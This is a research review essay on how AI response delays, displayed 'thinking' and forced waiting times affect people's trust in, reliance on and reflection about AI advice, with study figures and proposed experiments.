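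People often judge the quality of one another's work by the effort that seems to have gone into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. In an experiment by Kruger and colleagues, people preferred whichever of two paintings they were told had taken the artist 18 hours rather than 4. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested whether people judge machines the same way.

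### Slow predictions from algorithms and from people

The paper reports seven studies with 1,928 online participants, and a supplement adds two more studies. In most of them, participants imagined a job, such as forecasting sales for a consumer goods company, and judged predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read a short description of how quickly each prediction had arrived, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause". Participants did not have to wait through the pause, so slow predictions gave them no extra time to think, and the studies isolate what people infer from slowness.

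In the study that looked for an explanation, 486 people rated the accuracy of predictions from 1 to 7. On average, they rated a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 and quick ones 3.34, but rated an algorithm's slow predictions 4.69 and quick ones 4.91. Slowness lowered the algorithm's rating much less than it raised the colleague's, but the drop was statistically significant and appeared in most of the other studies too.

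Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard people think the task is. About 81% of participants said predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought a slow predictor had made more effort, whether it was a person or an algorithm. They rated a colleague's prediction as more accurate when they thought more effort had gone into it, but perceived effort made no difference to how accurate they rated the algorithm's prediction.

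This explains why people give a slow algorithm no credit for effort, but not why they rate its slow predictions lower than its quick ones. If its effort makes no difference to them, they should rate both the same. Efendić and colleagues accept that perceived effort doesn't explain the lower ratings. They suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but did not test this.

Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, varied task difficulty directly. Participants learned that either nine or ten valid pieces of information were available for a prediction, which made it easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. For difficult predictions, they rated slow answers as more accurate than quick ones. For easy predictions, one study found the reverse and the other found no difference. The pattern looked the same for colleagues and algorithms, but only about 50 people judged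 the algorithm in each study, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. In one of the supplementary studies, participants rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

#### From ratings to choices

In the last of the seven studies, 200 people saw a real algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a stated computing time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned £0.05 for each one that came true. The researchers had assigned the times at random, so a short time was no sign that a prediction was right. People still relied more on the quick predictions, which made up 63.5% of the 600 picks.

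Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose quick predictions 68% of the time, compared with 59% for British participants. This suggests that people rely more on speed when they know less about the subject. The paper doesn't separate picks of correct predictions from picks of wrong ones, so it shows a change in reliance but not whether overreliance changed.

In another study, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a quick one. A separate group of 50, who heard nothing about speed, averaged 3.54. Slow predictions therefore seem to have made people more likely to disregard the algorithm, while quick ones seem to have made little difference.

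The penalty for slow answers also grew with exposure. When 236 people each saw only quick or only slow football predictions, the slow ones scored 0.44 points lower on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth. Trust in a system that delays every case in a long queue might therefore fall over the first day, though twelve predictions are too few to show where the decline would stop.

### Slower answers from a chatbot

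The chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests the opposite. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and had them chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did three writing tasks, such as creating a slogan for a fictional product for teachers. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist.

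Each participant's time to first token was 2, 9 or 20 seconds throughout. The server held back the model's text until that time was up, then released it at a fixed speed, so the delay couldn't improve the answers. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the AI was thinking.

Participants rated the answers once, after all three tasks. Those who had waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7 on average, while those who had waited 9 or 20 seconds rated it 6.09 and 6.11. The gap between the shortest wait and the others is about a third of a standard deviation. The 9-second group also rated the answers as more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 against 6.19). Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

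The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how much text they copied, whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 new prompts for writing and 5.1 for advice. But logs of prompts and copying don't measure reliance, because the tasks had no right answers, the researchers planted no errors, and someone can copy a paragraph either to use it or to rewrite it.

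Participants' comments suggest that slow answers seemed more thoughtful because some people took the delay as a sign of effort. Of the 240 participants, 140 noticed a delay, but only 43 wrote that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 63 said the delay had made little or no difference. About 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits and in the advice tasks.

### Why the results differ

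The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, people thought a slower AI had put in more thought or effort, which are similar. The results differ on whether people thought this made the answer better. Tan and colleagues' participants rated slower answers as slightly more useful, but there was no detectable increase in their trust ratings. They didn't rate accuracy, which was the main question in most of Efendić and colleagues' studies, and a person can find an answer more considered without thinking it more likely to be true.

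Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the rest. People regard a sales forecast as easy for an algorithm, so a long pause looks wrong, but they may find a pause appropriate for advice to a friend because that seems hard. This follows from Efendić and colleagues' account, in which slowness helps when the task seems difficult.

People don't always welcome pauses in conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that participants rated slower agents as less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. Of 54 participants, 33 disliked the agent that took 6.5 seconds to reply, and 31 preferred the one that took 1.5 seconds. A pause of several seconds may interrupt a conversation, whereas someone who has typed a request for a slogan expects to wait a little.

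Reading about a delay also differs from sitting through one. Efendić and colleagues pointed out the speed of every prediction, and in one study mentioned it again in the question about accuracy. Among Tan and colleagues' participants, about a third of those who waited 9 seconds said afterwards that they had noticed no delay. People may be more likely to look for a meaning in a delay when it is pointed out to them. The length of the wait is less likely to explain the different findings, because the 11 to 13 seconds that counted as slow in the football study falls within the range that made the chatbot seem thoughtful.

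The studies are also six years apart. In that time, companies have released models that visibly "think" before they answer, and often offer a slow mode as the more capable one. People who know this have some reason to take a pause as a sign of quality. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 studies with users of such models, or compared those users with people who don't use them. Tan and colleagues expect that as models get faster, people may come to see quick answers as less shallow.

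#### The same words at two speeds

*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies a large natural experiment on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of asking the model for a new one, choosing between the two at random. For the same questions, a replay typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new answer appeared bit by bit over 4.3 seconds.

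Chen and colleagues could therefore compare votes on identical texts. Across 265 texts, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call a text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once. These results are hard to reconcile with a general belief that fast machines are more accurate, but they are consistent with the low ratings of the 2-second chatbot.

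Visitors penalised answers that appeared instantly, but among answers that unfolded on the screen, slower ones were not detectably more likely to win. Chen and colleagues used days when a provider's servers were busy to estimate the effect of slowness alone. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. A replay changes the way text appears as well as its speed, so readers may find text easier to follow when it unfolds. Votes for the better of two answers also measure preference, which may not carry over to decisions about whether to act on advice.

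Efendić and colleagues cite research by Kupor and colleagues in which people judged decisions most favorably when the amount of thought matched the difficulty. That idea fits most of these findings. On this account, users think an essay that appears in a third of a second got too little thought and a sales forecast that takes "an extended period of time" got too much. If this is right, a designer can't predict how a 20-second delay will affect trust without knowing how long users think the task should take.

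### Showing the AI at work

Many chatbots now fill the wait with a display of reasoning, which gives users a way to interpret the pause. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some saw a pane of "thinking" for 5 seconds before the reply. The text in the pane emphasized either emotional support or expertise, with a promise of evidence-based guidance.

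Participants who saw the expertise version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 on a scale of understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for those who saw no pane. The chatbot generated its suggestion from the same instructions in every group, so the expertise version raised the score without improving the advice. One participant wrote that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem and give a logical answer".

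The emotional version kept people waiting for the same 5 seconds and scored 65.4, which wasn't significantly higher than no pane. This suggests that the words mattered more than the wait, but the comparison group had neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) avoided this problem by showing people who got no reasoning an "AI is thinking" animation that lasted as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. If trust was higher with the brief reasoning than with the animation, the length of the wait can't be the cause. The same control would be useful in experiments on delays.

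Displayed reasoning can also mislead. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when they are incorrect. A model that actually spends longer reasoning does not always give a better answer either. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), more reasoning led gpt-oss-20b to attempt more factual questions that it lacked the information to answer, so it made more false statements. In one case, it started with a tentative guess at a year and became "fairly sure" of it after more reasoning. A user who took the longer wait as a sign of care would have been more inclined to believe that guess.

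### Telling distrust from reflection

If clerks follow wrong advice less often after a firm adds a delay, they may have studied the invoices, or they may have decided that a slow system is a poor one. Asking them how much they trust the system won't show which happened. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Either can change without the other. The interface tested in *PaperTrail* (2026) lowered people's trust in a language model's answers without changing how much they relied on them, and *Annie, Are You Okay* (2026) cites research in which reliance rose while trust stayed the same.

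A better test measures separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. People who distrust the advice follow less of both, while people who reflect on it can better tell good advice from bad, so they follow less wrong advice and about as much right advice as before, or more.

Comparing the fall in overreliance with the fall in agreement with right advice, in percentage points, can give the wrong answer, however. People who follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice rarely doubt the right advice. If they become a little warier of all advice, they drop the advice they were already unsure about, and more of that is wrong. Overreliance can then fall much further, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

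Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes, offers a correction:

separation = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that people accept advice when it seems convincing enough, and that how convincing the advice seems follows one bell curve for right advice and another of the same width for wrong advice. Under these assumptions, distrust makes people harder to convince but doesn't change the distance between the curves, while reflection increases that distance.

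The next table starts from the same invented people and shows how each response to a delay would look. Each change is half a standard deviation, and the AI is right 80% of the time in a choice between two options.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 80% |
| The delay causes distrust | 78% | 40% | 1.0 | 75% |
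| The delay causes reflection | 94% | 50% | 1.5 | 85% |
| The delay makes the advice seem more thoughtful | 96% | 77% | 1.0 | 82% |

Distrust reduces overreliance by 20 points here, twice as much as reflection does, but it makes decisions worse, so a firm that measured only overreliance would choose the wrong design.

#### Applying the test

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions more than with right ones, and the separation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. That is some evidence of reflection rather than just wariness, though it relies on the rough estimate given earlier and pools all three designs. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues also seemed more reflective when trials were longer, since they rejected more of the planted errors but no more of the other predictions. When the same researchers gave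 extra time only to low-confidence cases, agreement with the AI's confident predictions dropped, which looks more like distrust.

*Raising the Stakes* comes close to using this test, because it scores correct reliance on the AI and correct reliance on oneself separately. When the stakes were low, participants who took longer had lower odds of correctly relying on the AI (multiplied by 0.58 for each unit of time in the statistical model) and higher odds of correctly relying on themselves (multiplied by 3.09). They were warier of the AI in general, but the gain in correct self-reliance outweighed the loss in correct reliance on the AI. When the stakes were high, the multiplier for correct self-reliance was about 1, so taking longer brought no gain. The researchers measured how long people took but didn't control it, so people who were already sceptical may have worked more slowly.

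The test needs many cases in which the advice is wrong, and most experiments have too few. It also can't detect every kind of distrust. A clerk who suspects the system is faulty may examine the invoice more closely, and the separation would then rise because distrust had led to reflection. A designer might be happy with that result, but it would depend on the clerk still believing the system was faulty.

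To find out whether the time or the impression is responsible, an experimenter could vary the real wait and the stated computing time independently. Some participants would get the advice at once and others after 20 seconds. In each group, the screen would tell half the participants that the system took 1 second to compute the advice and the other half that it took 20 seconds. Both statements could be true if the experimenters had run the system beforehand at two speeds. If the stated time changes reliance among people who never waited, as it did in the football study, the delay works partly as a signal. If the real wait increases the separation whatever the stated time, people are using the wait to think.

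Chen and colleagues similarly propose telling half the readers of a chatbot's answers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of how much work the model did. If slow answers lost their advantage among those readers, the advantage must have come from apparent effort.

### When a wait makes the same answer more persuasive

A fixed delay is equally long before right and wrong answers, so its length can't help users tell them apart. If people take the delay as a sign of careful work, it makes every answer more convincing by the same amount. In that case, as the last row of the table shows, people follow more right advice, though there was little room for improvement there. Overreliance rises from 60% to 77%.

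Accuracy goes up by about 2 points in that example, because an AI that is right 80% of the time deserves more trust than these people gave it. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 70% to 67%. The AI has to be right about 74% of the time to break even. An employer who cares only about average accuracy might welcome the effect with a good system. But if a designer added the delay to help people catch the AI's errors, it would make them less likely to catch those errors.

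Whether a delay does this in practice is still uncertain. Tan and colleagues' participants found slower answers more thoughtful but didn't trust them more, and nobody measured whether they believed more false answers. The shift of half a standard deviation in the table is larger than Tan and colleagues' effect on thoughtfulness, and an effect on ratings may not carry over fully to decisions.

A delay that varies with the difficulty of the case could mislead people more than a fixed one. If a system takes longer on hard cases and gets more of them wrong, a long wait is a reason for caution. People who take the wait as a sign of effort would trust the system most on the cases where it is least reliable.

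Efendić's Maastricht University article *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* recommends that managers adjust a system's response time so that staff trust its predictions more, since algorithms tend to be more accurate than people. That might improve decisions on average, but staff would also accept more of the system's mistakes. Tan and colleagues object to managing trust this way on ethical grounds, because users can't check how long a system really needed, and an artificial delay can lead them to credit it with reasoning that never took place. They recommend telling users when a designer has set the response time, or letting users control it.

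Delays meant to reduce bias may also work better when people are told the reason for them. If the meal experiment had replaced its "processing" message with a countdown that asked people to find the main source of carbohydrates, they would have known what the time was for and had no reason to think better or worse of the AI because of the wait.

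## Whether people use the wait to think

People may not use a wait as intended, even when they are told what it is for. Those who favor delaying advice assume that people work on the problem until the advice appears, and those who favor a minimum decision time assume that people keep working on it afterwards. Researchers have asked participants what they did while they waited, and psychologists have tested whether forced delays improve answers to reasoning problems without AI.

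### What participants say they did

The most encouraging reports come from experiments in which Park and colleagues slowed down an algorithm that helped people make visual estimates. After interviewing participants in the in-person study, the researchers concluded that "the waiting was not time wasted". Participants often used it to think about the task and about how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two. In his thesis, Park describes this as deliberate thinking, and the argument for delaying advice depends on people doing almost exactly that.

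Chatbot users rarely reported anything similar. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Only 5 described using the time productively, for example by planning their next prompt or rereading the instructions. All 5 had waited 9 seconds per answer, and they made up about one in eleven of the participants who noticed that delay. None of the roughly 66 who noticed a 20-second delay reported using the time this way. Five people are too few to show that shorter waits are better for thinking, but there is no sign that the longer wait led to more thinking.

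The count is probably too low, because the question was about how the delay had affected people's use of the chatbot and their opinion of its answers. Someone who reread the task while waiting had little reason to mention it. Another 12 participants said they had changed how they prompted, for instance by putting more into each message to avoid a second wait. The delay made them plan more carefully, but they did so before it started. Participants also rated the tasks as about equally mentally demanding whether they had waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds, which is weak evidence that the longer waits didn't make them think harder.

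Rastogi and colleagues asked the 47 people in their first experiment, who had 10 to 25 seconds to judge each student, how often they had used all the time available. Fifteen said frequently, 24 occasionally, 6 rarely and 2 never. These answers are weak evidence that most people made good use of the time, because the question covered all four trial lengths at once. A participant who needed 12 seconds per student would have run out of time on every 10-second trial and sat idle at the end of all the others, and could truthfully have answered "occasionally".

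The same experiment recorded when each participant last clicked on an answer. Rastogi and colleagues caution that people may have gone on thinking after that click. Someone could also look away for 15 seconds and then click without having used the time to think.

#### Why the reports differ

The setting probably explains part of the difference. Someone in a laboratory has little to do during a wait except look at the task, while someone at home can check a phone. But people talking to a researcher face to face may also overstate how well they used the wait. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol give a reason to be careful with such descriptions in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (2020). They cite an experiment by Saribay and colleagues in which cues to think intuitively or reflectively changed how people described their own thinking, but not how well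 they did on a reasoning test.

What people can see while they wait also matters. They can keep examining a photograph that stays on the screen, but if the wait screen covers the case, they have to rely on memory. In the chatbot experiment, the task description stayed above the chat, so people could have reread it at any time, but few seem to have wanted to.

A more likely reason is that they had nothing left to work out. A person estimating something in a picture can always improve the estimate by looking again, but a person who has asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed the work over. The student task falls in between, because ten facts take a while to read and weigh, but then there is nothing new to find. If this is right, designers should expect people to use a delay when they can make visible progress on the case by themselves, and otherwise just to wait.

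### Delays on reasoning problems

Psychologists often use delays to make people reflect. In a typical experiment, some participants must answer within about 10 seconds, and others are told to think, or forced to wait, for about 20. Isler and colleagues point out that these experiments usually have no group that works at its own pace. As with Rastogi and colleagues' trials, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the delay helped or the deadline hurt. Isler and colleagues included two groups with no time rule to address this.

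#### A request to take 20 seconds

In one study, 1,748 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, were given four short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a runner passes the person in second place, and participants have to say what place the runner is now in. Many people say first, but the correct answer is second.

One group saw the words "Carefully consider your answer" and a timer counting up, and had instructions to think for at least 20 seconds before answering each question. The other groups either recalled an occasion when careful reasoning had paid off, justified each answer in writing, took a short training course on three common biases, or did both the training and the justifications. In the training, participants answered trick questions, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, and then read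 the right answer and an explanation. (It was Noah who had the ark.)

The table shows the score differences, in standard deviations, between each group and a control group that only wrote a neutral description of an object beforehand.

| Group | Time spent on the four questions | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 77 s | – |
| Asked to take 20 s per question | 91 s | −0.03 |
| Recalled careful reasoning | 72 s | −0.04 |
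| Justified each answer | 250 s | +0.40 |
| Trained beforehand | 82 s | +0.45 |
| Trained and justified each answer | 221 s | +0.47 |

The delay made no detectable difference. A second control group, which started immediately without writing anything, scored 0.05 standard deviations below the delay group, and that gap could also easily be due to chance.

The delay was a somewhat weak test because nothing stopped people from answering early. Although participants earned an extra £0.20 for following the instructions, 44.7% of the delay group answered early at least once. Those who always waited scored 2.70 out of 4, compared with 2.02 for the others. This gap doesn't show that waiting helped, because careful people are more likely both to follow instructions and to get trick questions right. If waiting had caused the gap, the delay group as a whole should have outscored the control group, and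 it did not.

The delay was also short compared with the time people took anyway. The control group averaged 19 seconds per question without any instruction, and the delay group averaged 23. A rule that adds only 4 seconds of thought can't do much, even if people follow it. The same goes for a screen lock that is shorter than people's usual reading time.

People didn't need much more time to answer better. The trained group spent 5 seconds longer than the control group on all four questions together, yet improved slightly more than the group that spent three times as long justifying its answers. Isler and colleagues conclude that guidance on how to reflect helps more than time to think or a reminder that reflection is useful. They acknowledge that the training may only have taught people how to handle trick questions. They measured its effect only immediately afterwards, so it's unknown whether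 a bank employee would still benefit a month later.

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2023), a follow-up with 3,667 people, tested eight ways of encouraging reflection and six ways of encouraging intuition. A brief delay again failed to increase reflection, and the longer version of the bias training worked best. To encourage reflection, Isler and Yilmaz recommend training, written justification or payment for correct answers. Their recommendations for encouraging intuition include time pressure, so their evidence suggests that hurrying people changes how they think even though a brief delay doesn't make them more reflective.

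#### A forced wait of 60 seconds

A stricter delay worked better in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (2024), in which Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin gave 598 people six questions with tempting wrong answers. One group worked at its own pace, one had at most 30 seconds per question, and one could not enter an answer for the first 60 seconds.

According to the paper's statistical model, people working at their own pace answered about 43% of the questions correctly. The forced wait raised this to about 49%, and the deadline lowered it to about 36%. The waiting group also gave slightly fewer of the tempting wrong answers, about 39% compared with 43%.

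The improvement was highly significant (p = 0.003) when the researchers treated every answer as separate evidence. But six answers from the same person aren't independent, because someone who is good at one of these questions tends to be good at the others. When the researchers counted each person once, the improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.060). The wait therefore probably helped a little, but it may have had no effect.

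The researchers also report that the wait helped men but not women. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the two effects is only about 1.2 times its standard error. It could easily be chance, so designers have little reason to expect delays to work only for men.

The two experiments are compatible, though they look contradictory. The improvement that Bilancini and colleagues found is about 0.2 standard deviations when counted per person. The 20-second experiment's margin of error allows an effect of up to about 0.14 standard deviations across the whole delay group, but people waited the full time on only two thirds of the questions. If the delay helped only on those questions, its effect there could have been as large as 0.2.

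The kind of question may also matter. Isler and colleagues chose questions that depend less on arithmetic and more on careful reading. Someone who has misread a question about a race has an answer that feels complete, so they have no reason to reread the question however long the wait, while someone doing a calculation can repeat it and may find a mistake. This is a guess, since no one tested both kinds of question under both kinds of delay.

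#### Time compared with a reason to think

Written justification is more promising than a timer, but it takes about a minute. People who justified their answers spent about 62 seconds per question, almost the same as the forced 60-second wait. Writing out reasons improved scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, and waiting improved them by about 0.2. The experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how people use the time matters at least as much as having it.

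These experiments are limited evidence about AI because nobody in them saw advice. They most resemble a minimum decision time, because they kept people on a problem that they could otherwise have answered and left. Delaying advice could help more easily. People who see the AI's answer immediately may accept it without thinking at all, so even a little work during the wait would be an improvement. For example, a delay might get people to look at an invoice even if it doesn't make them think harder about a race.

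The benefits of justifying decisions don't automatically carry over to AI advice either. In the manipulative chatbot experiment described earlier, making people write a response had no detectable benefit, but they were responding to a warning about the chatbot, not explaining a decision. Explaining a decision might help more, because people need a reason for it, and "the system said so" may seem weak to them once they have typed it.

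### People who enjoy thinking

If the benefit of a delay depends on people choosing to think, a delay should help some people more than others. Psychologists call the relevant trait need for cognition, and measure it by asking people how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants in the meal experiment four such questions and divided the participants at the median score, to check whether the forcing designs widened the gap between people who were already doing well and everyone else.

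The table compares the two halves. It pools the three forcing designs, of which the 30-second wait was one.

| | High need for cognition: advice at once | High: forcing designs | Low need for cognition: advice at once | Low: forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Found it when the advice was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
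| Followed the wrong suggestion about it | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Full replacement correct when the advice was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing designs mainly helped people who already enjoy thinking. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose with the forcing designs from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition, a statistically significant improvement. Among people low in need for cognition, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

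That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. The gains differ by 6 percentage points, and the paper's margins of error imply a standard error of about 4 points for that difference. On the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, the high group gained 21 points and the low group gained 17. So people who don't enjoy thinking may still benefit when the error is fairly easy to find, and the gap, if it is real, appears when they also have to find a good replacement.

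The low group also followed fewer wrong suggestions to begin with, 50% compared with 77%, but they seem to have followed less of the right advice too. By the same rough calculation as before, they chose the right ingredient on about 57% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 85% for the high group. They also made many more mistakes of their own. Many of them may have been paying little attention to anything on the screen, including the advice, rather than being sceptical of it.

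The separation measure from the section on slow answers is the strongest hint that the two groups responded differently. With the forcing designs, the high group's ability to tell right advice from wrong rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, and the low group's from about 0.2 to 0.3. The forcing designs also lowered the high group's trust in the AI, which could partly explain why it followed less wrong advice, but distrust alone wouldn't make it better at telling right advice from wrong. These figures come from small groups and rounded percentages, so the difference between gains of 0.4 and 0.1 may not appear in a larger experiment.

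The gap between people high and low in need for cognition could be larger for a plain timer than the pooled figures suggest, because a timer doesn't make anyone choose an answer before the advice appears, as the update design does. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter interventions might help people low in need for cognition. But a longer timer isn't stricter in the sense of requiring more thought, because people can sit through 60 seconds without thinking as easily as 30.

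Participants' difficulty ratings don't show clearly whether they thought harder. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the task about as difficult with the forcing designs (2.84) as with immediate advice (2.86), and much more difficult with no AI (3.66). If the forcing designs had got people to do the task themselves first, the ratings should have been closer to those for no AI. However, people who found the task harder also found the main carbohydrate source more often when the advice was wrong, as would be expected if they were thinking more. That is only a correlation, and each rating covers a whole block of meals.

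### How to tell thinking from waiting

Final answers alone can't show what people did during a delay. If overreliance falls, people may have used the wait to think, or they may have distrusted a slow system. A first emotional reaction may also have faded during the wait, which Isler and colleagues mention as another possible explanation for the effects of delays. If overreliance stays the same, people may have done nothing during the wait, or they may have formed a view and dropped it when the advice appeared.

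#### Asking for a private answer

An experimenter can ask people for their answer just before the advice appears. If people have been thinking about the case, their answers should be better after a 30-second wait than after a 5-second one.

The meal experiment shows why this would be useful. When the advice was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the main carbohydrate source only 27% of the time, against 49% for people with no AI. If people in the forcing designs formed the same views as people working alone, nearly half of those with a correct view must have given it up once they saw the suggestion. The other possibility is that many of them never formed a view. In the first case, a designer would need to help people defend a correct view, and in the second, give them a reason to form one.

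Buçinca and colleagues collected a first answer in their update design, which had no wait, but not in their wait design. Many of the other experiments with AI advice also collected a first answer. Srinivasan and Thomason collected theirs before the pause began, so it can't show whether people used the pause to think. Cao and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying how long people had before their first answer, but they limited that time and did not force people to wait.

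Asking for an answer also changes the behavior it is meant to measure, because people who expect a question will prepare for it. The delay then becomes a version of the update design. An experimenter can avoid this by asking each person only once, without warning, late in the session. With one answer per person, the experiment would need several hundred participants, but online experiments of this size are common.

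#### Watching what people do

Eye tracking could show whether people look at the case while they wait, and which parts they look at. In the meal task, someone who looks from the rice to the list of options is probably comparing the two. Cursor records are cheaper and work online, but many people read without moving the mouse. A web page can also record when a participant switches to another tab, which would identify some of those who left the task.

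The experiments on waiting in this section used much coarser records. Tan and colleagues logged prompts, edits, copying and pasting. The chat's send, edit and regenerate buttons didn't work while participants waited for an answer, so the logs contain little information about the wait itself. Rastogi and colleagues recorded clicks on the answer, and Buçinca and colleagues relied on answers and ratings.

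Total time on a case is easy for firms to record, but it is the least informative of these measures. In the 20-second experiment, the trained group did much better than the control group in about the same time. Gaze records would be more useful but not conclusive, because people can look at an invoice while thinking about something else.

#### Hiding the case during the wait

The clearest test would make two groups wait 20 seconds for advice from the same slow system but let only one group see the case during the wait. The other group would see a blank screen until the case and the advice appeared together, so they couldn't start work early. A third group would get the case and the advice with no wait.

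The table gives invented rates of overreliance to show how the test would separate the explanations.

| What the wait does | No wait | Wait, case hidden | Wait, case visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think about the case | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| People trust a slow AI less | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| People only wait | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Work on the case would probably explain only part of the benefit in a real experiment. If overreliance were 60% without a wait, 55% with a wait and the case hidden, and 45% with a wait and the case visible, about a third of the benefit would come from something else. Boredom could also distort the comparison, since people who have stared at a blank screen may hurry once the case appears. Giving the people who can't see the case a short, unrelated task during the wait would reduce that problem, though it might also tire them.

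Hua and colleagues hid their photographs only after people had seen them, so they tested the effect of having less time to look at the evidence. None of the delay experiments described here compared equal waits with and without the case on the screen. That comparison would need only a second version of the waiting screen.

The same experiment could test whether people need a prompt to think during the wait. Tan and colleagues suggest pairing a pause with a small question, such as what the user expects the answer to include, and testing whether the question makes the wait more useful. Half of the people who can see the case could get such a question, and the other half only a countdown. If overreliance fell only in the group with the question, a timer alone would not be enough, and the designer could try the question without the timer.

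## Frustration, workarounds and the cost of waiting

A wait that gives people time to think also takes time from their other work, and they may dislike it enough to look for a way around it. Designers have long treated any wait as a drawback. Tan and Yin summarize the usual guidance that a response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within about 1 second keeps the user's train of thought intact, and attention starts to drift after about 10 seconds. A 30-second advice delay is three times that 10-second threshold.

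According to recent work, the number of seconds matters less than the thresholds suggest, because a wait can feel short or long depending on what people expect and see on the screen. Waits may also change how people work. Tan and Nov (2026), in *Counting the Wait*, cite an experiment by Liu and Heer in which every action in a data-exploration tool took an extra half second. People explored less of the data and came up with fewer observations and hypotheses, and they still did worse after the delay was removed. Designers of mandatory delays want the opposite effect, but the delay in this experiment interrupted people's own exploration, whereas an advice delay holds back only the AI's answer and leaves people free to work on the case.

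### How people rate forced waits

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate each design from 1 to 5. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than advice that appeared at once (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs frequently (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but these two differences could be due to chance. They liked working without AI least (3.13).

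These ratings don't show well how annoying the wait was. The questionnaire had no question about frustration, and a 30-second wait doesn't make a system complicated. The higher complexity ratings may come mostly from the other two forcing designs, which added a button or a second round of answers. Ratings didn't differ significantly among the three designs, but the groups were too small to reliably detect a moderate dislike of waiting.

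Participants who trusted and liked a system more also did worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it protects people from the AI's mistakes. But the correlation may have a simpler cause. People who trust an AI tend to accept its suggestions, including the wrong ones, so they would do worse in those cases with any design, even if nobody minded having to think.

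People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the forcing designs, yet they were significantly less keen to use them frequently (3.44) than to use a system that gave advice at once (3.75). People who enjoy such thinking less showed no such drop. If employees can choose whether to use a system with delays, those who would benefit most may be the first to stop using it.

In Tan and Yin's chatbot experiment, about 10 of the 140 participants who noticed a delay (about 7%) called it frustrating, worrying or disruptive, and such comments became more common as the waits got longer. All 240 participants also rated their frustration from 0 to 100. The average ratings were low, between 10.3 and 16.9, and didn't differ significantly between waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds.

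#### Why a paid session may understate annoyance

Participants in the chatbot experiment sent about 5.7 new prompts on average, so those with the 20-second delay waited only about two minutes in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. An employee who handles 100 cases a day and waits 20 seconds on each would spend over half an hour a day waiting.

Tan and Yin acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually tolerant of delays, because they had no deadlines, no colleagues depending on them and no money at stake. Each participant also experienced only one speed, whereas people in the conversation experiment described earlier could compare agents, and most disliked the one that took several seconds to reply. The ratings come only from people who finished the survey, so they leave out anyone who gave up because of the waits.

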